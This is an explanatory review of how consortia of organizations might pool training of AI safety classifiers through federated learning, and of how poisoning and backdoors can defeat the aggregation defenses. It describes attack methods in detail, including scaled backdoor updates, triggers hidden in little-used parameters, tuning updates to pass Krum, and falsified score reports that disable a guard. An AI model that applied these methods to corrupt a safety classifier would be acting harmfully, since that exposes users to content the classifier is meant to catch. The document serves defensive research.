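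**Stolen credentials need a quick response.** A credential proves only that the sender has the right key, so an intruder who steals keys from three members can act as all three without inventing an identity. In the hospital system, the issuer can revoke a credential, and the registry then rejects new updates and attempts to reuse the old credential. But an update accepted before the revocation still counts in that round, and revocation does not undo earlier damage to the model. Short expiry dates limit how long an unnoticed thief can take part. Keys locked inside dedicated hardware are harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the member's servers may still use them.

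### When honest members share a supplier

Members can also make the same mistake when every identity is genuine. Suppose six of ten companies buy labels from the same vendor, whose staff mistake a new investment scam for ordinary advertising. For a parameter that helps to detect the scam, those six members send −1 and the other four correctly send +1. The plain mean is −0.2. A trimmed mean that discards two values from each end gives −0.33, and the median and Krum both give −1. The robust rules produce a larger error than the plain mean because the mistaken members are the majority.

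Identity checks would admit all six, since they are real companies with separate owners. A reputation score based on agreement with the group would penalize the four that were right. FoolsGold might reduce the weight of the six, but it could do the same to six companies that shared an accurate vendor.

In the hospital study, ten label-flipping sybils trained on real records in the normal way and reduced the median's AUC to 0.186. Ten real hospitals that had bought reversed labels from one vendor could do similar damage, and the gate would let them in. A real vendor is more likely to get one category wrong than every label, so the harm would probably be narrower but harder to notice.

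A poisoned public dataset can spread a backdoor in the same way, without the attacker having to join. Averaging dilutes one malicious member's change, but if all ten members learn the same backdoor from the dataset, it enters the shared model at full strength.

The consortium can look for such dependencies at admission by asking applicants to name their labeling vendors, public datasets and main software suppliers, which doesn't require revealing private examples. The coordinator can count the members that rely on each one and compare that with the number of bad members its rule can withstand. If the rule can withstand three, a vendor that serves four members is a risk even when nobody is malicious. A vendor that serves three is also a risk, because a single attacker elsewhere in the group could push the total over the limit.

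Unlike subsidiaries of one company, members that share a vendor should not have to share a vote. They have different users and examples, and most of their labels may be right. It would be better to ask some of them to use another vendor for the categories where a shared mistake would do the most harm.

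## What can protect the shared classifier when aggregation is not enough?

Identity checks keep out fake members, but a real member can still send poisoned updates that resemble normal ones closely enough to pass a robust aggregation rule. The coordinator can check updates against examples it trusts, test and retrain the merged classifier, or keep the members' classifiers separate and combine their outputs by vote. Most of these safeguards need clean data or extra computing power, and some need access to information that members want to keep private.

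### Weighting members by agreement with trusted examples

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the coordinator a small training set of its own. In each round, the coordinator does the following:

1. It trains a copy of the shared model on its trusted examples, as a member would, and so obtains its own update.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between each member's update and its own. This is the member's trust score, except that a negative similarity counts as 0.
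3. It rescales every member's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

In symbols,

**combined update = (t₁u₁ + t₂u₂ + … + tₖuₖ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ)**

where t₁ is the first member's trust score, u₁ is its rescaled update, and k is the number of members.

FLTrust worked well with only 100 trusted examples. One test used color photographs and 100 members, 20 of them malicious. An attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the error rate to 72% under that rule and 75% under the median, but only 20% under FLTrust. Without an attack, the error rate was 16% under plain averaging and 18% under FLTrust. A backdoor planted with scaled updates worked 96% of the time under both the trimmed mean and the median, and 2% of the time under FLTrust. The members' data were still needed, since a model trained only on the 100 trusted examples had an error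 rate of 21% on handwritten digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority, because the coordinator judges updates against its own examples rather than against other members' updates. On the digits, it still worked when 90% of members were malicious. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust. Under that attack, FLTrust's error rates were at most four percentage points higher than those of plain averaging with no attack. However, the attack was designed to make the model worse in general, not to plant a backdoor.

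An update containing a backdoor could still get a high trust score. Suppose an attacker's update has a part of length 0.8 in the direction of the coordinator's update, and a part of length 0.6 at right angles to it that teaches the model to respond to a trigger. The attacker's trust score is 0.8, while an honest member with unusual data might score only 0.5. The trusted examples do not contain the trigger, so the coordinator has no basis for rejecting the second part. This may be why FLTrust only partly stopped the backdoor in the phishing classifier.

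FLTrust's proof holds for any number of attackers but gives little assurance for a large classifier. It assumes a bowl-shaped error surface and trusted examples from the same source as the members' data. Its bound on the error also grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of trusted examples. For 395 million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is about 2,000.

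### Who chooses the trusted examples?

The trusted set has to resemble the members' data reasonably well. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing more and more of the set from one class. When 40% of the trusted digits came from one class, error rates stayed at or below 8% under every attack. At 60%, one attack raised the error rate to 89% when members had similar data. On photographs, a set with 80% of its examples from one class ruined the model even without an attacker.

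A safety consortium would find it hard to build a balanced trusted set. If 100 examples covered the 13 risk categories in WildGuard's training data, each category would get about eight, and new kinds of harm would get none. Suppose a specialist's update has a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 3 for a harm that the trusted set lacks. Its trust score would be 0.32, compared with 0.71 for a member whose shared and individual parts are equal in length.

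Members' policies also differ, and whoever labels the trusted examples decides which policy the classifier learns. A few disputed prompts would barely affect a member's score early in training, when every member is teaching the model to recognize obvious harm. Once the model handles the obvious cases, disputed prompts may account for much of each update. A member with a more permissive policy than the coordinator could then have a negative similarity and lose all its influence.

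Members could include only examples that they all label the same way, and leave disputed content to separate cutoffs or models. Each member could propose an equal number of examples, and the others could reject any they considered wrong. But members would have to show one another their examples, and a malicious member could slip in a few poisoned ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the trusted set is poisoned, and suggest that the coordinator's own employees create it. Nayak says a clean central dataset is not always realistic among regulated institutions.

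*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) needs less real data because it adds synthetic examples to a small clean set. Its coordinator also scores members on fairness, meaning how similarly their models treat groups such as men and women. This protects against members who deliberately make the model unfair, but the consortium must also agree on which groups to compare.

### Testing before release

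Before each release, the coordinator and the members can test the new classifier on examples kept out of training. Such tests can detect general damage and widespread false labels. They work best when the tester compares the new version with the previous one on the same examples and scores each category separately, because an overall score could hide a serious failure in a rare category.

Members can run these tests on their private data and report only the results. A malicious member could block a good release by reporting a false failure, so the coordinator might ask for supporting examples or for a second member to confirm the problem. But for a rare harm, only one member may be able to notice a real failure.

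Tests rarely reveal a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 27 trillion possibilities. Testing them all at a million phrases per second would take about ten months, and the trigger could also be longer or consist of odd punctuation.

A natural trigger is also easy to miss. Suppose the classifier lets through every dangerous question about one poison, and such questions make up one in 20,000 prompts. A random test set of 10,000 prompts has only a 39% chance of including even one. If it does, the miss looks like an ordinary error. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly assumes that a defender cannot measure the attack success rate in practice.

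### Retraining after pooling

The coordinator can also train the merged classifier further on trusted examples. Ye and colleagues repaired most of the damage to their chat model this way, but that attack had no backdoor trigger. Trusted examples do not contain the trigger, so further training removes a backdoor only if it changes the parameters enough to disrupt the backdoor, and too much change would damage the classifier's other abilities.

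Fenaux and colleagues tested a version of retraining that starts with a high learning rate and clips the gradients to keep training stable. They used 20 members, color photographs and 2,000 trusted images, 4% of all the training data and slightly fewer than one member held. Retraining removed an ordinary backdoor that a single attacker had planted. But when the attacker enlarged its updates to embed the backdoor more firmly, the backdoor still worked 87% of the time after retraining.

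Another way to make a backdoor last is to hide it in parameters that the main task hardly uses. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) designed an attack that picks the least important 1% of the parameters in each layer. It flips the signs of some of them and adjusts the trigger, both to make the network react more strongly to the trigger. Ordinary training then links the trigger to the attacker's chosen label. Fang and Chen expected the backdoor to survive further training because it has little effect on these parameters.

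Methods that refine the merged model can also reduce its accuracy. Fang and Chen tested three of them on photographs, with no attacker present, and accuracy fell from 71.7% under plain averaging to between 63.3% and 70.0%. Retraining a safety classifier could also weaken what a specialist taught it about a rare harm if the trusted set has no examples of that harm.

### Combining a robust rule with retraining

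Fenaux and colleagues argue that robust aggregation rules block updates that are far from the honest ones but let small changes through, while retraining removes only the backdoors that rest on small changes. An attacker can therefore defeat either defense alone by choosing the right size of change. If the coordinator uses both, the attacker needs a change small enough to pass the rule but large enough to survive retraining, and there may be no such size.

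They tested this idea against an unusually strong attacker, who sees every honest update and knows the coordinator's rule and all its settings before sending anything. Against Krum, for example, the attacker sends

**update = a × backdoored update + (1 − a) × honest mean**

and simulates Krum to find the largest a, between 0 and 1, at which Krum still selects the update.

The table shows how many of the 20 members the attacker needed to control to break each rule, alone and with retraining. The researchers tested up to eight. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. Multi-Metrics ranks updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. Median of means is the median with bucketing. The success rates and accuracies are for each rule with retraining. In the first three rows, the attacker controlled eight members. In the others, it controlled the number that broke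 the defense.

| Rule | Attackers needed, rule alone | Attackers needed, with retraining | Backdoor success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The first three combinations also held on handwritten digits and when members had different data. These results are among the best against a strong backdoor attacker, but "held" means only that the backdoor worked less than half of the time. A success rate of 35.5% would be a serious weakness in a safety classifier, because a user can rephrase a harmful request and try again. If attempts succeeded independently, at least one of three would get past the classifier 73% of the time.

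The three successful combinations also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5 to 10 percentage points, from the 84.6% the model achieved with eight attackers and no defense.

The researchers did not design a new attack against each combination. They argue that the best attack on the robust rule is also the best attack on the combination, because it makes the largest change that the rule allows. That holds if the size of the change is all that matters, but Fang and Chen's attack suggests that it also matters which parameters change. The combinations did reduce the success rate of Neurotoxin, which also targets little-used parameters, to about 4% or less. The published comparison with older attacks does not include A3FL or IBA, which adapt the trigger to the model. All the tests used images.

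### Noise and certificates

Clipping and random noise can also blur an attacker's contribution. Noise is a common way to protect privacy, but Nayak's simulation gives little evidence that it also protects against poisoning. Five of the 20 institutions were malicious, and they reversed their updates and doubled them. Plain averaging reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 84.1% without an attack. With clipping and noise, accuracy was 66.3%. The trimmed mean reached 76.7% on its own but only 65.1% with clipping and noise, because noise makes honest updates harder to tell apart from malicious ones. However, Nayak chose the noise to protect privacy, not to stop attacks.

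*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses clipping and noise to obtain a mathematical guarantee about individual answers. After each round, the coordinator scales down the model's parameters if their overall size exceeds a limit, then adds random noise to every parameter. When training ends, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their answers to each input. If the vote is clear enough, the coordinator can certify that the answer to that input would have been the same if the attackers had not altered their training examples.

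The certificate covers only alterations up to a certain size. For attackers who all behave in the same way, the limit is proportional to

**noise / (number of attackers × weight of each × scaling of their updates × poisoned share of their data)**

and is higher when the vote is clearer. More noise therefore allows a stronger guarantee but makes the classifier less accurate.

For the digit test's default settings, with one attacker among 20 members and a vote of 70% to 10%, the formula gives a limit of about 1.3. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, and turning two is 1.4, so the certificate would cover a one-pixel trigger but not a two-pixel one. In a group of ten, one attacker would have twice the weight, and the limit would fall to about 0.64. Two attackers in that group would lower it to 0.32. Both limits are too low to cover a one-pixel trigger.

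CRFL has several limitations that make it unsuitable for a safety consortium. Its proof assumes that attackers strike in only one round and that the error surface is bowl-shaped. Xie and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, not on a neural network, usually with one attacker among 20 or 50 members. The bounds they calculated measure only changes to the input, but an attacker on a safety classifier would also change the label. The coordinator also has to assume how strongly the attackers scaled their updates and how much data they poisoned.

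### Voting instead of merging

A consortium can train several classifiers on different members' data and let them vote, instead of merging updates. A backdoor in one classifier then controls only one vote. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proves how many malicious members such a vote can withstand, whatever those members send.

Each classifier in their method learns from a group of s members, drawn from all k members. If f members are malicious, the share of groups without an attacker is C(k − f, s) / C(k, s), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b members from a. In the worst case, every classifier with an attacker in its group switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The leading label still wins if

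**leader's share − runner-up's share > 2 − 2 × C(k − f, s) / C(k, s)**

The table applies this to ten members. It shows the lead that the winning label must exceed, where 1 would be a unanimous vote.

| Members per classifier | Classifiers to train | Lead to exceed, one attacker | Lead to exceed, two attackers | Most attackers it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 2 |
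| 3 | 120 | 0.60 | no guarantee | 1 |

Larger groups make each classifier more accurate, but one attacker affects more classifiers. In a test with 1,000 members, 500 classifiers and groups of ten, accuracy on handwritten digits was guaranteed to be at least 88% with 20 malicious members, but with 61, there was no guarantee. A test closer in size to a consortium used phone sensor data from 30 people to recognize activities such as walking and sitting. It needed 435 classifiers, one for every pair of people, and there was no guarantee with nine malicious members. Without attackers, voting was less accurate than a single shared model in both tests. *FLCert* (2022) extends the approach and also takes a majority vote among models trained on subsets of the members.

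A safety classifier can flag an input with less than a majority vote. Suppose each of ten members trains a classifier alone, and the group flags an input if at least three of the classifiers do. Suppose also that each honest classifier catches a difficult kind of harmful content half of the time and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable content, and that their errors are independent. The malicious classifiers always vote "acceptable" on harmful content and "harmful" on acceptable content. These are the results for thresholds of three and five votes.

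| Malicious classifiers | Harmful content missed, three votes | Acceptable content flagged, three votes | Harmful content missed, five votes | Acceptable content flagged, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 1.2% | 37.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 7.1% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 33.7% | 63.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 100% | 77.3% | 4.4% |

A low threshold limits the damage from backdoors that hide harmful content, but makes it easier for attackers to block acceptable content. With a threshold of three, three malicious members could block a competitor's web address on their own. A higher threshold prevents that but misses much more harmful content. Voting would also help less than the table suggests because real classifiers would make some of the same mistakes, particularly if they started from the same language model or used the same labeling vendor.

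Voting also gives up much of the benefit of pooling. If only two members have seen a new kind of extortion message, only two classifiers may recognize it, and a threshold of three votes would let it through. The group could allow a specialist's classifier to flag content in its own category without other votes, but a backdoor in that classifier would then be enough to let such content through.

Running ten classifiers takes about ten times as much compute as running one. Ten models the size of LeanGuard would together have almost 4 billion parameters, comparable to one larger guard model. The 45 classifiers needed for pairs of members would have about 18 billion. The system can stop as soon as the outcome is certain, but for acceptable content that takes at least eight of the ten votes, so stopping early saves at most a fifth of the compute.

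Voting makes it easy to expel a member. When each classifier comes from one member, the group can remove that member's influence completely by deleting its classifier. Expelling a member from a merged model leaves some of its influence in place.

### Inspecting updates without seeing them

Robust rules, trust scores and reputation scores all need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. The coordinator could still test and retrain the merged classifier.

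The group can keep updates private and still inspect them if it computes the robust rule on encrypted data. *SAFEFL* (Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues, 2023) does this with secure multi-party computation, in which several servers jointly calculate a result without seeing the inputs. Each member splits every number in its update into random-looking parts, such as 5 into 812 and −807, and sends one part to each server. A single part reveals nothing, but the servers can work together to calculate the trust scores and the weighted average from the parts.

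Gehlhar and colleagues first compared 14 aggregation rules without encryption, on a phone-sensor task with 30 members, six of them malicious. The accuracy of FLTrust, FLAME and DnC always stayed within five percentage points of what plain averaging achieves when there is no attack. The researchers chose FLTrust for the encrypted version because it was the easiest of the three to compute under encryption. The table compares the resources that FLTrust and plain averaging each need for 50 encrypted rounds with three servers.

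| What the servers may do | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| One may try to learn secrets but follows the protocol | 1 GB, 0.12 hours | 16 GB, 0.27 hours |
| One may break the protocol | 4 GB, 0.33 hours | 63 GB, 0.49 hours |
| Two may break the protocol | 3,644 GB, 4.9 hours | 57,191 GB, 17.6 hours |

The robust rule needed about 16 times as much communication as plain averaging in every case. In the strictest setting, it also took 3.6 times as long. The classifier in this test had only about 3,400 parameters. If communication grows in proportion to the number of parameters and members, a ten-member group training all of LeanGuard's 395 million parameters would exchange tens of terabytes per round in the middle setting. LoRA updates, which contain far fewer numbers, would reduce this considerably.

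Encryption also prevents the coordinator from looking at a company's update to find out why if the update's trust score suddenly drops. Members could agree in advance on when the servers may jointly reveal a suspicious update, though that would weaken the privacy that encryption provides.

### Training inside trusted hardware

A consortium could instead train one classifier centrally inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that keeps even the machine's operator from reading the data. Members would send encrypted examples, and only the finished classifier would leave the hardware. Such hardware can also issue a certificate that a result came from running a particular program on particular inputs (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Members could use this certificate to check that the operator ran the agreed training code.

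If the hardware is secure, this arrangement would rule out model poisoning, because members would supply only examples and the agreed code would calculate every change to the model. The code could also inspect the data in ways that a coordinator in federated learning cannot. It could remove duplicates, find prompts that members label differently, and limit how many examples any member supplies in a category.

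Data poisoning would still be possible because, as Allen and colleagues point out, a system of this kind can verify where data came from but not whether it is correct. The hardware would still train on a phishing address that a member had labeled as safe. Bowers and colleagues planted a backdoor in a safety classifier using so few poisoned examples that one member of a consortium could easily supply them.

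Trusted hardware also does not remove the legal obstacles to sharing, because the examples still leave the organization that holds them, even if nobody can read them where they arrive. A company barred from transferring its users' messages would need legal advice on whether encryption changes that, and a hotline could not assume that it is allowed to send abuse imagery to a shared machine. Federated learning with trusted hardware at each member would avoid the transfer and could certify that members ran the agreed training code, but a member could still supply false labels.

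## Is pooling worth the risk for a group of known organizations?

In attack experiments, the attacker often controls 20% or more of the members. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that nobody could control such a large share of a real system, and that defenses that need little computation are enough against realistic shares. Their argument is convincing for a system of millions of phones but weaker for a group of ten organizations.

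### The case that the danger is overstated

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic upper limit on an attacker's share at 0.1% of members for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. For Gboard, 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at the researchers' assumed price of $25 each. The attacker would also have to hide the phones from Google's abuse detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changed.

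At these shares, attacks meant to cause general damage did little harm. With plain averaging, accuracy on color photographs fell from 86.6% to 85.1% under data poisoning and to 82.9% under model poisoning. Model poisoning did more harm on shopping records, where accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.4%. But Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm clipping each kept the loss to about one point or less on every dataset. Norm clipping needs the least computation of the three and protected the model as well as the other two did. Limiting how many examples each member may train on also worked very well against data poisoning.

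Much of this resilience in large systems comes from random selection. In the photograph test, the coordinator picked 25 of 1,000 members per round, so a single malicious member would miss 97.5% of rounds on average.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* extends the argument to backdoors. When 1% to 10% of members were malicious and members were selected at random, several attacks that looked strong in idealized tests became unstable or visibly lowered ordinary accuracy. Software developers have not prioritized robust rules either. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators the study lists offer Krum or a similar defense.

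Shejwalkar and colleagues consider groups of institutions even safer than groups of phones. They call model poisoning impractical among institutions because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. An attacker would have to persuade several members to risk violating their contracts, or break into one member's systems and stay inside for a long time. They argue that ordinary data breaches are brief and let intruders steal information but not change how a company's systems work.

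The researchers therefore tested only data poisoning, in a simulated group of 50 organizations that each collected data from many users. Some users were malicious and supplied up to 100 times as much data as an average user. The attacks had a negligible effect even with plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organizations.

Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, ran a test closer to pooled safety training. They simulated 20 organizations that jointly trained one classifier for spam text messages and another for malicious Android apps. Some organizations reversed all their labels, and the coordinator used plain averaging. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

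| Organizations with reversed labels | Share of the group | Loss on spam | Loss on malicious apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 50.2 | 3.6 |

By these figures, one member of ten that mislabeled everything would lower a spam classifier's accuracy by about one point. The loss from two would be larger and harder to predict, since results at 20% varied widely between runs. In a version of the test with many small devices, 30% of them malicious, Multi-Krum cut the loss on spam from 41.8 points to 2.4. These results are somewhat reassuring for a consortium that worries mainly about careless labeling.

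The spam test is a rare example of an attack on a classifier that several organizations train together to detect unwanted text. But Bi and colleagues also ruled out model poisoning among organizations because they considered members under contract trustworthy, and both studies measured only general damage without testing a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defenses, even though it barely affects overall accuracy.

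### Why ten members are different

A limit of 0.1% compromised members is meaningless for a small group, because one organization is 1% of a group of 100 and 10% of a group of ten. *BadSampler* (2024), which presents a data poisoning attack, revises the realistic range for groups of organizations to between two and ten members, with up to 10% compromised. In a group of fewer than ten, even one bad member exceeds the 10% limit. That member also takes part in every round, unlike a randomly selected phone.

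Suppose that each of ten members has a 5% chance of being compromised during the life of the project, and that these events are independent. The chance that all ten stay clean is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

| Compromised members | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one | 40% |
| At least two | 8.6% |
| At least three | 1.2% |

With a million phones and the same 5% risk, almost exactly 5% would be compromised. A group of ten will probably have either no attacker or one with twice that share. If a compromise does happen, there is a 79% chance that it involves only one member. **A single bad member is therefore the case to plan for.**

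The 5% is only an illustration, but the result does not depend heavily on it. At 1% per member, the chance of at least one compromise is still almost 10%. If 5% is the risk per year, the chance that at least one member is compromised within five years is 92%.

The assumption that members are compromised independently fails when they share suppliers. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that an intruder gains control of four members by compromising a software supplier they all use. The chance of at least one bad member barely changes, from 40% to 41%, but the chance of three or more, which is more serious, rises from 1.2% to 3.1%. The group should still plan for one bad member first.

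One attacker in ten is well within the formal limits of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Those limits matter less for backdoors, though. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, one attacker among 20 members broke both Krum and norm clipping. *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports better results for a group of ten whose members all take part in every round. Its own detector, FeRA, kept the backdoor's success rate below 2% by examining the internal representations of members' models. The robust learning rate kept it to 2.4% when members had similar data, while FoolsGold let it exceed 60%. Mouri and colleagues also found FoolsGold unreliable when there were few attackers, as is likely in a small consortium.

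### What a contract can prevent

Contracts make deliberate sabotage less likely. A known company that poisoned a shared model would risk lawsuits, criminal charges and its reputation, while the owner of a hacked phone risks nothing. A contract can also require security audits and prompt notice of any intrusion. But these agreements take time, and according to *From Pilots to Production* (2026), contracting rather than computing power sets the pace of deployment in commercial federated learning.

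But the agreement does not bind an intruder who controls an honest company's servers, and the company may not know that it is breaking the agreement. The intruder also may not need to stay long, because under plain averaging one scaled update can plant a backdoor in a single round. Norm clipping limits the size of each update, so the attacker would have to stay for many rounds. A brief breach is therefore less dangerous to a group that uses clipping than to one that does not.

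Contracts also do little about poison that arrives through a member's users. The 50-organization test suggests that such poison rarely lowers overall accuracy, but a few dozen examples with a trigger can be enough to create a backdoor.

### What pooling gains

Pooling has real benefits, though researchers have measured them mostly in small simulations. FedMod, the moderation system that Zia and colleagues designed for Mastodon, averages each server's 172-million-parameter language model with those of two similar servers. This improved detection of harmful posts by 12.69% over servers that trained alone, measured as a relative gain in macro-F1. Detection of posts by bots improved by 5.8%, and prediction of content warnings by 9.4%.

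The gain was larger when data were scarcer. Going from two partners to ten improved the score by a further 4.2% when each server had 128 labeled posts, and by 19.6% when it had only 16. Large companies with millions of labeled examples should therefore expect less from pooling in common categories. They may still gain a lot in rare categories, where even they have few examples.

Zia and colleagues did not compare FedMod with a model trained centrally on all the posts, and did not test deliberate attackers. Their test of opposite policies partly substitutes for a test of attackers. When a quarter of the servers reversed every label, the rest still did 4.7% better than they would have alone. They leave defenses against malicious servers, such as reputation scores, to future work.

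FGLGuard, described in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, protects teams of AI agents that send each other messages. It represents a team's work as a graph, with agents as points and messages as connections, and gives each agent a risk score. It can block an unsafe answer or have the agent rewrite it. The detector has only about 500,000 parameters. In the main tests, four simulated operators each trained the detector on their own records and then shared the resulting updates.

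The table shows how well different guards recognized unsafe episodes in three public test sets. The measure is AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Guard | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, a general content filter | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| G-Safeguard, trained on other data | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Each operator training alone | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| G-Safeguard, trained centrally on all operators' data | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
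| FGLGuard, trained by pooling updates | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Pooling beat training alone by 0.06 to 0.13. Its lead over central training is less meaningful, because the centrally trained detector had a somewhat different design. A fairer comparison used the same detector for both methods and operators from four domains. Pooling scored within 0.03 of central training in every domain (0.998 versus 0.998, 0.673 versus 0.662, 0.797 versus 0.798, and 0.589 versus 0.619).

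In the main tests, however, each operator had a random share of the same data. When the researchers divided the data so unevenly that half of the operators had no unsafe episodes, the pooled guard scored only 0.58. Central training still scored about 0.7, and operators training alone scored 0.51. Data from real organizations would probably be split less evenly than in the main tests but more evenly than in this one.

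The researchers did not test malicious members, but two features of the design affect how much damage one could do. First, FGLGuard gives each domain equal weight, however many members or examples it has, so a member cannot increase its domain's influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset or splitting itself into two members. But if an attacker is the only member in one of four domains, it has 25% of the weight.

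Second, after training, each operator scores its own test episodes and reports the scores and correct labels to the coordinator. The coordinator then chooses the threshold that catches the most unsafe episodes while blocking at most 10% of safe ones. An attacker could report a score of 0.999 for all its safe episodes. If these made up a quarter of all the safe episodes, any threshold below 0.999 would appear to block at least 25% of safe episodes. The coordinator would have to raise the threshold above 0.999, and the guard would block almost nothing. A robust aggregation rule could not prevent this, because the attack does not involve the update. The coordinator could instead calculate a threshold from each member's scores and take the median, or let each operator set its own.

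### Pooling compared with the alternatives

An organization that wants a better classifier has at least three options besides pooling updates.

| Option | Gain in detection | Privacy | Exposure to poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train alone | None from other organizations | Data and model stay in-house | The organization's own users, suppliers and public data |
| Share reviewed examples | Up to that of central training, for content that members can share | Other members see the examples | Poisoned examples, which recipients can inspect and delete |
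| Adopt one developer's classifier | Depends on how well it fits the organization's content | No sharing if the classifier runs locally | The developer and its data |
| Pool updates | Close to central training if members' data are similar | Examples stay in-house, but updates can leak | Every member, in every round |

Sharing training examples rather than model updates makes poison easier to find. A reviewer can see that someone has labeled a dangerous request acceptable, but cannot see this in millions of parameter changes. Each recipient can also relabel the examples to fit its own policy, which resolves policy conflicts that pooled updates cannot. If ten members each contributed 1,000 examples and each review took one minute, one person working full time could check all 10,000 in about four weeks.

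Review would miss some attacks. An attacker could put the same odd phrase in many harmless prompts and correctly label them acceptable, which would teach the classifier to associate the phrase with acceptable content. If reviewers later discovered this, they could delete those examples and retrain the classifier.

The main limit on pooling is what members may share. Phishing addresses and invented jailbreak prompts are fairly easy to exchange, but private messages are harder, and most organizations cannot share abuse imagery at all. Converting text into embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent meaning, does not solve the problem, because earlier research recovered nearly the exact text from them. FGLGuard's developers rejected embeddings for this reason.

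Pooling updates is more private than sharing examples, but not completely private. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) argues that federated learning cannot safeguard private data when members train a language model. A malicious member can increase the leakage by tracking how the shared model changes from round to round. Secure aggregation would not stop this, since every member receives the shared model.

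**Adopting one developer's classifier** avoids both problems if the organization can run it on its own servers. If it runs on the developer's servers, the organization has to upload its content. Zia and colleagues give this as one reason Mastodon servers should not depend on Perspective, the scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. They add that its categories may not match a server's rules and that it may not remain free.

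Ready-made guards can also be a poor fit for the task. In the FGLGuard tests, they often did little better than guessing, partly because the general content filter was not built to judge how agents interact. Further training on an organization's own data can help considerably, as Noh and Baek found with Llama Guard 3. Neither the FedMod nor the FGLGuard study compared pooling with a ready-made safety classifier that had been further trained on local data. For many organizations, that is the most realistic alternative to pooling, so the published gains over each organization training alone may overstate what pooling would add.

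### When the gain outweighs a backdoor

Suppose an organization's own classifier catches 70% of harmful content, and a pooled one catches 78% but has a backdoor that lets through everything containing a trigger. If a share x of harmful content contains the trigger, the pooled classifier catches 0.78 × (1 − x) of all harmful content. That is more than the organization's own classifier catches as long as x is below about 10%.

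For spam or ordinary phishing, an attacker would need to use the backdoor on a very large scale to cancel the benefit. But attackers might save it for the content that matters most to them. If each item with the trigger does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 1.1%. For questions about biological weapons, a single success could outweigh years of better spam detection. **Pooling therefore makes more sense for common, limited harms than for rare, catastrophic ones.**

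The organization can improve these odds by keeping its own classifier alongside the pooled one and blocking whatever either one flags. If the trigger doesn't affect the organization's own classifier, that classifier would still catch about 70% of the content that the backdoor lets through. The organization would have to run two classifiers and accept more false positives, including any that a malicious member had planted.
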